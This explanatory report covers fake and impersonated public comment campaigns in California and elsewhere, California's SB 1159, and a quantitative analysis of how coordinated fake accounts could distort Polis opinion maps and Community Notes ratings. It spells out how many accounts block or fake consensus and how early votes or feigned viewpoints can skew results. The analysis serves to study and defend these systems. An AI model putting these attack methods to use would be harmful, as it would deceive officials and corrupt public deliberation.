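Unnamed agency insiders told the Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed the emails had made "the ultimate difference", but this is weak evidence because he and Clevinger were advertising their services in a sponsored article. The insiders had less to gain, but they based their view on the unusual number of emails, which does not show that any member changed position. Neither the Times nor Takemura quotes a board member who said the emails had changed their position.

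Board members gave other reasons for rejecting the rules. Floodlight's report on the vote, *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, cites concerns about costs for property owners and manufacturers and about whether the electric grid could meet the extra demand. Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, said they would penalise people by making household appliances more expensive. The board then agreed 7–4 to consider weaker options, so at least some members objected more to the strictness of these rules than to having rules at all.

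The board members were also under pressure from other directions. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass local resolutions against the rules. A coalition that included SoCalGas had weakened and delayed the proposal before the vote, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*. US Attorney Bill Essayli had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many opponents raised concerns about cost and the grid, as the board members did.

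Some board members are county politicians with other seats to defend, and a resolution from a city council in their own county may have worried them more than the emails did. The emails could still have helped opponents by making a vote against the rules look popular. Supporters also sent thousands of comments, according to a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica republished as *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*.

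Clevinger said his side had won "by one vote". The vote was 7–5, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie, and two would have reversed the result. Any of these pressures could therefore have been decisive, and the evidence doesn't show which was. The emails were probably one influence among several, and their authenticity matters whether or not they decided the outcome.

### Similar cases in the Bay Area and North Carolina

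The evidence of impersonation is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, although the campaign there was much smaller. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group, used the platform Speak4 to email the board of the regional air district, which was considering its own rules on gas appliances. Speak4 advertises AI-written letters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had not written the emails sent in their names. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* reports that one of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called his a forgery. The group behind the campaign denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

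Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, an article for the climate news site DeSmog, counts at least 85 letters sent through the software company. If the ten disowned letters are among them, they make up about 12 per cent of the 85. Their share of the whole campaign is unknown, because 85 is a minimum count. Green also found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the council was campaigning against the rules. The council did not say what the money was for. Takemura dates the disowned emails to 2025, so the payment came after them and is poor evidence that Chevron funded them. In spring 2026, the air district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year.

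In North Carolina, CiviClick handled emails supporting a proposed gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be their constituents and learned that those people had sent nothing and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. E&E News reported this in 2025, before the Times published its investigation. Replying to senders is feasible with a handful of emails but much harder with 20,000.

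### Requests for a criminal investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman to investigate the Southern California campaign. They also publicised a search tool, built from public records, that lets residents check whether the district received a comment in their name.

In March, Bay Area advocates made a similar request about the Speak4 emails to Bonta and three district attorneys in their region, according to the Sierra Club (2026). Twenty-two state and local elected officials then asked for an investigation of both campaigns. Takemura reported in March that no formal investigation had begun, and nobody appears to have announced one since. Prosecutors could demand CiviClick's records of consent and the name of Klink's client, which outsiders don't have.

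The district is considering more aggressive checks of the emails it received. For future rules, it may introduce a secure portal for comments or require human verification.

### California's SB 1159

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 on February 18, 2026, the day after the Times published its investigation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) summarises a version of the bill that excluded AI systems from words such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. Cabaldon wanted to let agencies ignore machine-made requests for records or speaking time. Nobody had been treating software as a person, however, so the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis from June, acknowledged that it was "not entirely clear" what the bill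 would change.

The committee's amendments made the bill more substantive. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person has submitted information to a government agency or otherwise engaged with it. It also protects people who use AI to take part on their own behalf, including people with disabilities who rely on assistive technology, provided their activity is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" in volume and frequency. This protection covers a shop owner who has a chatbot draft her letter, but may not cover someone who has it draft 500.

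Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials had no reliable way to tell which comments came from humans and might dismiss a real person as a machine. To judge accurately, officials would have to question people about themselves, although California's open-meetings law lets the public comment anonymously or under an alias. The groups also pointed out that mass emails can be fraudulent without any AI. Local governments supported the bill, as did the Bay Area's air district, which had received the Speak4 emails.

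The Assembly passed SB 1159 74–0 on August 13, and the Senate approved the amended version 37–0 a week later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and, like most California laws, it should take effect on January 1.

The new ban might not have applied to the campaign that prompted it. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the letters, the ban would not cover even proven impersonation unless the forger had used AI in some other way. Nor would it cover someone who copies names from a stolen list into identical letters, as a contractor did in 2017, though laws against fraud or identity theft might apply. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own.

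Enforcement would also be difficult. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that another California statute requires large AI developers to provide. But the Assembly committee describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would be of little use for checking emails.

### Software that helps residents object

Cabaldon and the Assembly committee both cited a British service called Objector as a sign of the same problem, although it works differently. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. Residents give the software a planning application they oppose, and it looks for grounds for objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It then writes an objection letter, a speech for the planning committee and a video aimed at councillors.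 The committee took its account from a November 2025 Guardian report, which warned that such services could bring the planning system to a halt.

If the resident reads the letter and sends it under their own name, nobody is deceived about who is speaking. The planning officer can judge the objection on its grounds and ask the resident about it. The software may also help people who could never have spared hundreds of hours. A Californian who used such a tool to oppose one building on their own street would be exercising a right that SB 1159 expressly protects, even though its preamble cites British planning objections as evidence of the threat. Planning Magazine describes a British service that automatically sends a citizen's comment to every project under review. This practice would be much harder to defend as ordinary participation, even with a real person behind it.

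Even when people use AI honestly, officials have more and longer objections to read, and they lose a rough indication of how strongly people feel. Cabaldon, a former mayor, told the magazine that public comment has always required some effort, and that this helped him judge what mattered to people. Software can now produce in minutes a letter that would once have taken a weekend to write. Councillors can still weigh its argument, but they can no longer infer much about the author's commitment from its length or polish.

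## How fake participants could distort a Polis opinion map

Polis is open-source opinion-mapping software in which participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. Organisers have used it with groups of 40 to 40,000 people, according to *Polis*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains the software.

Polis votes are easier to fake than the comments forged to the FCC and the Southern California air district, because those needed some text and a name, while a vote takes one click and, in the default setup, no name. The effect of fake votes is less clear, since organisers use Polis to find agreement between groups, and a thousand extra votes from one side may hardly affect that.

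The best-known Polis conversation took place in Taiwan in 2015, when taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public gave their views on regulating Uber. It was run through vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers built after a government minister appealed for one. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, has said that the organisers set the agenda for a meeting with Uber and the taxi companies using only statements that a supermajority of every group supported, so a single group's rejection kept a statement off the agenda. Anyone who could make a group appear, or change what a group seemed to think, would therefore have had some control over what the meeting discussed.

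### From votes to a map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. All five authors belonged to the organisations behind the software. The software stores votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. It records agree as +1, pass as 0 and disagree as −1.

Polis's table of votes is mostly empty because few people vote on every statement. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations with complete voting records. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and a typical participant voted on about 32 of them. The software fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote. If 60 people agreed with a statement (+1) and 40 disagreed (−1), everyone who did not vote on it gets +0.2.

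Fake votes change these averages. If 100 fake accounts disagree with the same statement, its average drops from +0.2 to −0.4. The next step subtracts the average from every cell in the column, so people who did not vote end up at zero with or without the fake votes. But a real person who agreed goes from 0.8 above the average to 1.4 above it. She moves further from the centre of the map even though her own votes have not changed.

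Polis leaves out participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would clump together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this number "somewhat arbitrary". The rule removes people who quickly lose interest, but a fake account can pass it by voting on seven statements. In the Uber conversation, 1,238 of the close to 2,000 participants remained after this filter. Moderators also cut nearly 200 statements to 98.

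Principal component analysis then reduces each row to two coordinates. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining difference. In the Uber conversation, the first direction separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes. The second had more to do with attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2 per cent. The map left out more than 70 per cent of the variation, so two people side by side on it could still have disagreed about a lot.

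The software fills in most of the cells for people who voted on few statements, which pulls them towards the centre. It corrects for this by multiplying each participant's coordinates by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the participant voted on. With 98 statements, the coordinates of someone who cast the minimum of seven votes are multiplied by √14, or about 3.7. An account can therefore end up far from the centre after very few votes.

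Finally, the software divides the map into groups with *k*-means clustering. This method starts with *k* centre points, assigns every participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters, mainly to save computing time, and then merges them into between two and five opinion groups. It picks the number of groups with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer participants are to their own group than to the nearest other group. To keep the grouping from changing too often, the software adopts a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row. The 1,238 people in the Uber conversation formed two groups.

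Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, doubts that ordinary clustering suits opinion mapping, because it can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. This is a problem even if every participant is real, and it also means a fake account can belong to a group without resembling most of its members.

### The consensus score

For each statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

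*P* = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

where both counts cover only that group. The added 1 and 2 keep small numbers from producing extreme results. A group with no votes on the statement gets *P* = ½, and a single agree vote gives ⅔ instead of 100 per cent. *Group-aware consensus* is the product of *P* over all the groups. It is high only if every group tends to agree, and Small and colleagues chose it to protect minorities from being outvoted.

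In this illustration, a conversation has 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and everyone votes on every statement. On one statement, 90 per cent of A and 85 per cent of B agree, so the score is 541/602 × 341/402, or about 0.76. On another, 90 per cent of A but only 20 per cent of B agree, so the score is about 0.18. The table shows what happens when fake accounts join.

| Statement and fake accounts | Score | Share of all accounts that agree |
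| --- | --- | --- |
| Popular statement, no fakes | 0.76 | 88% |
| 100 fakes disagree and form a third group | 0.007 | 80% |
| 100 fakes disagree from inside group B | 0.61 | 80% |
| Divisive statement, no fakes | 0.18 | 62% |
| 400 fakes agree from inside group B | 0.54 | 73% |
| 400 fakes agree and form a third group | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 fakes agree from inside group A | 0.20 | 87% |

A hundred fake participants who form their own group can almost completely block a consensus. The software multiplies the statement's group-aware consensus score by the new group's *P*, which is 1/102. Four-fifths of all accounts still agree with the statement, but it now ranks near the bottom of any list ordered by that score.

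Faking a consensus takes far more accounts than blocking one. If 400 fakes double the size of group B, the divisive statement still reaches only 0.54. Matching the popular statement's 0.76 would take about 1,700. Putting fakes who agree with the statement in a third group would not help, because that group's *P* cannot exceed 1, so multiplying by it cannot raise the score. Blocking requires adding only one low factor, whereas faking a consensus requires raising a factor that is already low, in a group that still includes every real person who disagreed.

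The last row of the table bears on Tang's repeated claim that 2,000 people who vote identically do not make their group grow. Tang said that on the Uber map a thousand of them would "just be a dot". This is right about the map, since identical voters land on the same point. It is also nearly right about the score when the newcomers join a side that already agrees, where 2,000 accounts raise it by only 0.02. But *P* counts every account, even when they share a point on the map, so the same 2,000 inside group B would raise the score from 0.18 to 0.78. Polis therefore resists a crowd that supports its own side much better than it resists accounts that the software has placed on the other side.

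Theorists of voting have found a similar trade-off. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues that separates two kinds of protection for a group deciding whether to change the status quo. *Sybil safety* means that fake voters cannot force a change that the genuine voters oppose. *Sybil liveness* means that the genuine voters can make a change that the fakes oppose. Suppose a share σ of all the voters are fake. If every fake votes yes, a proposal should still need half of the genuine voters, so the threshold has to be at least

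σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2.

If every fake votes no, the genuine voters, who make up 1 − σ of the total, must be able to reach that threshold alone. Both conditions can hold only while σ is below one-third, which is also the limit Shahaf and colleagues give for liveness. A higher threshold makes support harder to fake but easier to block. Polis doesn't use such a threshold, but a score that requires agreement in every group is similarly strict and also makes support easier to block.

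Small conversations are much easier to distort. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a vTaiwan conversation about regulating AI in December 2024, in which 104 people voted online and the software found five opinion groups, an average of about 21 people each. In a group of 20 where four people agree with a statement, 20 fake accounts would raise *P* from 0.23 to 0.60, about the same effect as 400 accounts in the larger example. The vTaiwan organisers used the online results to guide a workshop in Taipei three days after the vote closed, where 44 participants could object in person to anything that looked wrong.

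Fake participants who join a group can also change how Polis describes it. Polis chooses statements to represent each group by comparing how likely its members are to vote a certain way with how likely everyone else is. In the divisive example, assuming that everyone who did not agree disagreed, members of B are about 7.9 times as likely to disagree as members of A. After the 400 fakes join B, that ratio falls to about 4. In the summary that officials read, another statement may then replace the objection that had best set B apart.

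### What the example assumes

These figures depend on where the clustering puts the fake accounts. The 100 blockers need a group of their own, and voting oddly on one statement out of 98 would not get them one. They would have to differ from both real groups on enough statements to land in an empty part of the map, and the software would have to choose three groups over two. If it put them in group B instead, the score would fall only from 0.76 to 0.61, as in the third row of the table.

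Voting identically might help 100 fake accounts get a separate group. The silhouette coefficient is highest when the members of a group are very close together, and identical accounts have no distance between them. But the first round of clustering may merge all 100 into a single point, and Small and colleagues do not explain how much weight such a point carries in the second round. Finding out would require testing the software with realistic votes, and no such test seems to have been published.

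The 400 accounts that fake a consensus have to vote like group B on almost everything but differ from it on the target statement. Whoever runs them needs to know how B votes, which Polis's optional live display shows. Organisers can turn the display off while voting is open, although the developers believe that seeing the groups encourages people to look for common ground.

So the attack that takes less effort is also easier to notice. A facilitator who checks each group's agreement will see 90 per cent, 85 per cent and zero, and will ask who the hundred people in the third group are. The infiltrators are spread through a real group and disagree with it about one thing, as many real people do. A facilitator may notice how many of them there are, but probably won't be able to identify them from their individual votes.

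A hundred real taxi drivers who share a depot and a grievance could produce the same voting pattern as the third group, and Polis exists partly to stop a larger crowd from drowning them out. If the organisers ignored all small groups that vote alike, they would remove the attack but also exclude the people whom group-aware consensus protects. To decide what to do about the third group, they need to know whether separate people are behind the accounts, and the table of votes does not show this.

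The groups are also less stable than they look in a finished report. The final map depends partly on the order in which people voted, because each time new votes arrive, the software starts from its previous positions instead of calculating afresh. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42, usually a higher one. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct. He also could not reproduce the reported groups from the data that Polis exports.

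Recalculating the map can change the number of groups even if no accounts are removed, which makes it harder to clean up after an attack. Suppose an organiser deletes 100 suspicious accounts, recalculates the map and finds two groups where the report had three. The fakes may have caused the third group, or it might have disappeared in the recalculation anyway. A fair comparison needs two fresh calculations, one with the suspicious accounts and one without them.

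### Early votes and what people are shown

Fake accounts can also affect a conversation through the statements that real people get to see. Participants cannot choose what to vote on next. The software picks statements at random, giving each a weight:

priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

Here *a* and *p* are the estimated shares of agree and pass votes, calculated like *P* above but over all participants, and *N* is the number of votes on the statement so far. *E*, the statement's extremity, measures how far from the centre of the map someone would be if they had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. The last factor starts at 9 when a statement has no votes and falls towards 1 as votes arrive, which gives new statements a chance to be seen.

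Early votes strongly affect a statement's priority under this formula. Two statements with equal extremity might each have five votes, all agrees for the first and all passes for the second. Both *a* and 1 − *p* are then 6/7 for the first statement and 1/7 for the second, so the first has 36², or 1,296, times the priority. Gelauff points out that a statement that gets a handful of passes at the start may hardly be shown again, which leaves few later voters able to correct the impression. One person using five browser windows could cast those five passes, as could five real people who found the wording confusing.

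Disagree votes do less damage at first, but the gap in priority between statements with agree votes and those with disagree votes widens as votes accumulate. Gelauff calculates that, for two statements with equal extremity, one with ten agree votes has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes, and that the ratio is 961 at thirty votes. This favours statements that people like, which may be one reason about 82 per cent of the statements he examined drew more agreement than disagreement.

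The order in which statements are shown matters more when the list is long. In 48 of Gelauff's conversations, organisers offered few enough statements that the median participant voted on 93 per cent of them, so the order would make little difference. In another 64, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent, so a statement with a low priority could easily miss most of the people who would have supported it. A short list is therefore a partial defence, but it leaves participants less room to raise issues the organisers had not thought of.

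Under Polis's intended formula for prioritizing statements, fake participants can make a statement less likely to be shown by passing on it early. This was not possible in the 2015 Uber conversation, because Polis gave all statements equal priority until January 2018. Gelauff found that a bug brought equal priority back between March 2025 and July 2026. The intended formula is now working again.

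### Fake statements and the people who moderate them

Writing statements used to take some effort, and about ten people vote for every one who writes a statement, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*. A language model removes most of that effort, but someone still has to read the statements it writes.

Organisers already reject many of the statements participants submit, about 45 per cent across the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by length of list. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises them to reject nonsense, duplicates and statements that combine two ideas. Nonsense is quick to recognise, but spotting a duplicate takes longer because the moderator has to remember all the earlier statements. A plausible statement from a fake account may break none of these rules.

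How fake statements affect other participants depends on the moderation setting. Under strict moderation, which the Polis project describes as the default, nobody sees a statement until a moderator approves it, so a flood of fake statements lengthens the queue for everyone. The delay matters because conversations are short, with a median of 11 days, and only 8.5 per cent of participants are known to return for a second session. If a real statement waits three days for approval, most of the people who voted in those three days will never see it.

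Under permissive moderation, statements appear at once and moderators can remove them later. Until then, participants have to sort through the statements themselves, and their attention is limited. The median participant casts 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. If half of the available statements were fake and the software chose evenly among all of them, about 14 of those votes would be wasted on fakes. The software also temporarily gives new statements higher priority, so a steady stream of new fakes could draw a disproportionate share of votes. In the conversations that Gelauff collected, real people had cast about 160,000 votes on statements that organisers later rejected, and the software ignores those votes when it draws the map.

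Submitting the same statement in many different wordings can also distort the map. The software does not analyse the statements' wording, so twenty versions of one complaint become twenty separate columns in the table. If each participant votes the same way on all twenty, the complaint accounts for much more of the variation, and principal component analysis will tend to turn the map's main axis towards it. One person could therefore make a minor dispute look like the main division in a community without casting any fake votes. Moderators can prevent this if they notice the duplicates and reject them.

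Hurried moderators will also reject some real statements. The author gets no notice of the decision, so she cannot complain. A moderator who regrets a rejection cannot reverse it and has to paste the text back in as a new statement from the organisers. For conversations that run for weeks, the project suggests closing submissions after a while, since by then most new statements are repeats. That also limits how long anyone can flood the queue, though real participants who arrive late can no longer add statements.

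### Who counts as a participant

Organisers decide how much Polis checks. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*, part of which dates from 2020, describes four main options.

| Setting | What connects votes to a person | What the setting costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous voting | A cookie stored in the browser | Nothing for participants, but one person can vote many times |
| Social login | A Facebook or Twitter account | Excludes people without an account, or unwilling to use it |
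| Single-use links | A link sent to each person on a list | The organiser needs a list, and nobody else can take part |
| External identifiers | A code from the organiser's own records | The organiser can connect votes with names |

By default, Polis lets people vote without logging in but requires a social media account to submit a statement. The developers wanted as few barriers to voting as possible. They acknowledge that someone who uses private browser windows can vote an unlimited number of times, and that someone who returns on a different device is unintentionally counted as a new participant. The number of participants that a Polis report gives for an anonymous conversation is therefore a count of browser cookies.

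In the rough formula for the cost of an attack, *n* × *p*, anonymous voting brings the price *p* of an identity close to zero. Social login leaves the identity check to Facebook or X and raises *p* to the price of a social media account. The project acknowledges that people can still create fake accounts, and says only that the social networks limit how fast they can do so.

Single-use links offer stronger protection, because an attacker cannot create more of them. An organiser who sends 500 links to 500 tenants will receive at most 500 sets of votes, and the votes can remain anonymous. However, the organiser needs an accurate list of eligible people, and anyone not on it cannot vote. This suits a housing association better than a national consultation, unless the organiser picks the list at random from the whole population, as Taiwan later did by text message. The Polis documentation is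 unclear about how easily organisers can get these links. An older passage describes them as a hidden feature that someone has to turn on.

External identifiers suit an organisation that already has a login system and its members' records. The organisation can use them to compare votes by age or district, but participants have to trust it with their opinions. On a subject like corporal punishment, which vTaiwan has discussed on Polis, some people might keep quiet or vote more cautiously if their names were attached.

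The Polis software has changed since the older parts of that page were written. A recent copy of the code includes cryptographic keys for authenticating participants and support for a standard login protocol. A signed key lets the server recognise a returning participant, but it does not show that the participant has only one key. Gelauff, who was concerned with returning participants rather than attackers, recommends that organisers consider a stronger login to track participants between visits.

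*What we think about Polis*, published on agoracitizen.network, argues that one person can pose as several participants by using multiple devices or VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, and that this keeps Polis from growing beyond trusted communities. The Agora Citizen Network was planning a rival platform with its own defence against these "Sybil attacks", so it had a reason to stress the problem. Polis's own documentation confirms that one person can pose as several, but the claim about growth is harder to accept. The German political movement Aufstehen used a version of Polis in 2018 and recorded more than 33,000 participants. The published votes don't show how many separate people took part, but the lack of identity checks did not stop the organisers from using Polis.

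### The operators' view of gaming

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges on a short page, *Gaming Polis*, that there are several ways to game the software, but says many of them "would be trivial to detect in the underlying data". It gives no details because it thinks they would speed up an arms race. It thinks gaming is not a concern for most organisations, and it invites large ones that are worried to discuss defences, including access controls and later analysis of the votes.

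The Polis project claims only that "many" of the methods can be detected, which is plausible for crude attacks. Polis exports a time for every vote, so an analyst can look for accounts that vote on thirty statements in two seconds, or for hundreds of accounts with the same votes in the same order. An attacker who has read about these obvious signs can avoid them, and the project has published no test of how many fakes such checks would catch or how many real people they would flag by mistake.

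After voting closes, an analyst can delete fake votes and redraw the map, but can't show a buried statement to people who have already left. If fake "pass" votes kept a good proposal from most participants for a week, deleting those votes leaves the proposal with very few votes. Checking for fake votes while voting is still open would help more, as would reopening the conversation for a few days and showing the neglected statements first.

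The project also maintains that a one-sided turnout is not gaming. If one camp sends a large number of people, the organisers learn how opinions vary within that camp and where they overlap with everyone else's, and its members see statements they might not otherwise have seen. The same distinction separates a mass comment campaign from a Sybil attack, and Polis handles a mass campaign better than a simple count does. In the table above, 2,000 extra supporters on one side raised overall agreement from 62 to 87 per cent but moved the consensus score only from 0.18 to 0.20. This position assumes that each participant is a different person. In an anonymous conversation, 500 members of one camp could leave a very similar record to one member who opened 500 browser windows.

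### Known attacks

There seems to be no published account of an attack on a Polis conversation. Gelauff comes closest, having left out two of the 271 conversations he collected because of "vote-integrity concerns", but he does not explain what was wrong with them. Community Notes, by comparison, has at least one reported case of coordinated manipulation, described in Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on community notes*.

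The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there have been none. Nobody keeps a public list of Polis conversations, the exported votes are anonymous, and most organisers have no reason to look for attacks. But attacks may also be rare, because most conversations are small and have little direct influence on policy, so few people would have had much to gain. If governments began to rely on Polis for contested decisions, attackers would have more to gain and undetected attacks could do more harm.

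In October 2023, the British Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on a "smokefree generation" and restrictions on disposable vapes. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the consultation three years later in the journal *Tobacco Control*. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the department had classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. These contained only multiple-choice answers. All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9 per cent of those opposed the restrictions. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

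Maani and Gilmore reported that the department had classified 76 per cent of responses as coming from bots, though University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) credits the finding to them. They could not check the classification or identify who was responsible. Nothing in the reported details required AI, since a simple script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times, but the Guardian called the senders AI bots.

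This attack fits the project's description of an attack that is trivial to detect, since tens of thousands of responses had the same unusual pattern. A more careful attacker would have varied the answers, and the department might then have counted them. Polis requires seven votes and these accounts answered only three questions, so it would have kept them off the map in any conversation of ordinary length, but four more clicks per account would have met the requirement.

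## How coordinated accounts could fake agreement in Community Notes

Like Polis, Community Notes infers people's viewpoints from their votes, but it places them along a single line and doesn't sort them into groups. Contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Someone who could fake that agreement could attach a misleading note to an accurate post.

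Birdwatch, the pilot version that Twitter launched in 2021, at first used a much simpler rule that required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, cite researchers who found that coordinated accounts could abuse this rule. If five out of ten raters liked a note, 22 more supporters would lift it over 84 per cent, whoever they were. Twitter replaced the rule with a model that takes each rater's viewpoint into account, and X and Meta now use models of this kind.

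### How the model scores a note

The model predicts each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater position × note position)

The global average reflects how favourably people rate notes in general, and rater leniency is how much more or less generous one person is than the rest. The *rater position* is a number that represents a rater's viewpoint, and the *note position* represents the viewpoint a note appeals to. The model multiplies the two positions and adds the product to the predicted rating. For a note at 0.6, this raises the prediction by 0.3 for a rater at 0.5 and lowers it by 0.3 for a rater at −0.5. The *note intercept* is the part of a note's support that the other terms don't explain. A note that one camp rates highly and the other rates poorly gets a position far from zero and a low intercept, however large the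 first camp is.

X's software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, then calculates all these numbers together, choosing the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. It uses no information about anyone's politics, but people who rate alike end up with similar positions. The line usually corresponds to political orientation, though which end is positive is arbitrary.

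According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a note becomes eligible for public display when its intercept passes about 0.40. In X's data, the global average and the typical rater's leniency are each about 0.17. For a note at the threshold, the model predicts a rating of 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.40 = 0.74 from a typical rater at position zero, where the model's last term is zero. The median note in the study has an intercept of 0.24, which gives a predicted rating of 0.58 from the same rater.

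Once the rater positions are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note position. The line's height where the rater position is zero is the intercept, which estimates how someone midway between the camps would rate the note.

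### An example with ten raters

The following example leaves out the two constant terms, so the height needed for display is 0.74 instead of 0.40. It also leaves out *regularisation*, a penalty in the real model that pulls every value towards zero unless the ratings are good evidence for a different value.

Five raters at +0.5 rate a note 1, and five at −0.5 rate it 0. A line through these ratings rises from 0 on one side to 1 on the other, with a height of 0.5 at the centre. If three fake raters who appear to stand at −0.5 then rate the note 1, the average on that side rises from 0 to 3/8, or 0.375, while the average on the other side stays at 1. The line's height at the centre rises to (1 + 0.375)/2, or about 0.69.

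| Fake raters who rate the note 1 | Share of all ratings that are 1 | Height at the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 at +0.5 | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 at +0.5 | over 99% | 0.50 |
| 3 at 0 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 3 at −0.5 | 62% | 0.69 |
| 5 at −0.5 | 67% | 0.75 |

Bridging-based ranking protects against fake supporters on the side that already likes the note. Even a thousand of them would achieve nothing, because the average there is already 1. But five fake raters on the other side are enough to pass 0.74, whereas the old 84 per cent rule would have required 22. An attacker who can place accounts on that side may therefore need fewer of them than before.

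The row for position zero applies to new accounts. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that regularisation keeps a new rater near zero until enough ratings accumulate, so the model treats a newcomer as neutral. In the bare model, a fake account with almost no history would therefore have more influence than one that openly supported the note's side.

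The scores of real notes are usually harder to change than this example suggests. X's version of the penalty is equally strong whether a note has ten ratings or a thousand, so it limits the scores of notes with few ratings the most.

### Feigned viewpoints

The model is vulnerable because it determines a rater's position entirely from past ratings. If an account has rated notes like a conservative, the model assigns it a conservative position, whatever its owner believes. If one person runs several accounts with different histories and they all rate the same note "helpful", the model counts their ratings as agreement across the political divide. Selvam et al. call this synthetic consensus, and producing it requires no software bug or break-in.

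Ten real people could fake agreement between camps in the same way, using their own accounts, if they decided together in advance which viewpoints to imitate. This would not be a Sybil attack, since each account would belong to a separate person. Identity checks would not stop it for the same reason.

*Gaming Consensus* was a joint project of Stanford University and X, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and Selvam is a former intern on the team. They know the system well, but they have an interest in showing that X has dealt with the problem. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can at least check the results for the core model.

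The researchers added ratings from 100 simulated accounts to the public data from January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and ran the scoring model again. The model placed these accounts at positions spread between −0.4 and 0.4. Real raters range from about −1 to 1, so the simulated accounts could pass for members of either side but not for its most extreme members.

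Selvam and colleagues then measured how many extra ratings it would take to push a note over the threshold. For each note, they repeatedly added the single rating that would raise the intercept most and recalculated the score, until the note passed 0.40. They examined notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

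| Notes with an intercept below | Fake raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake raters between −1 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 ("not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (25th percentile) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7 per cent figure in the paper's abstract, for notes below the median, depends on the assumption that fake raters can take any position found among real ones. The 7.0 per cent figure is better supported, because it uses only the range of positions that the simulated accounts reached. Attackers would not need to hit their intended positions exactly. When the researchers moved each position at random by up to 0.15, 99 per cent of notes needed at most one more rating.

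Most of the vulnerable notes below the median are fairly close to it. If the percentiles refer to the same set of notes, the figures imply that fewer than ten ratings could push through about 13 to 20 per cent of notes between the 25th percentile and the median, but at most 1 per cent of those in the bottom quarter. So few ratings could not push through any of the notes that raters had clearly rejected.

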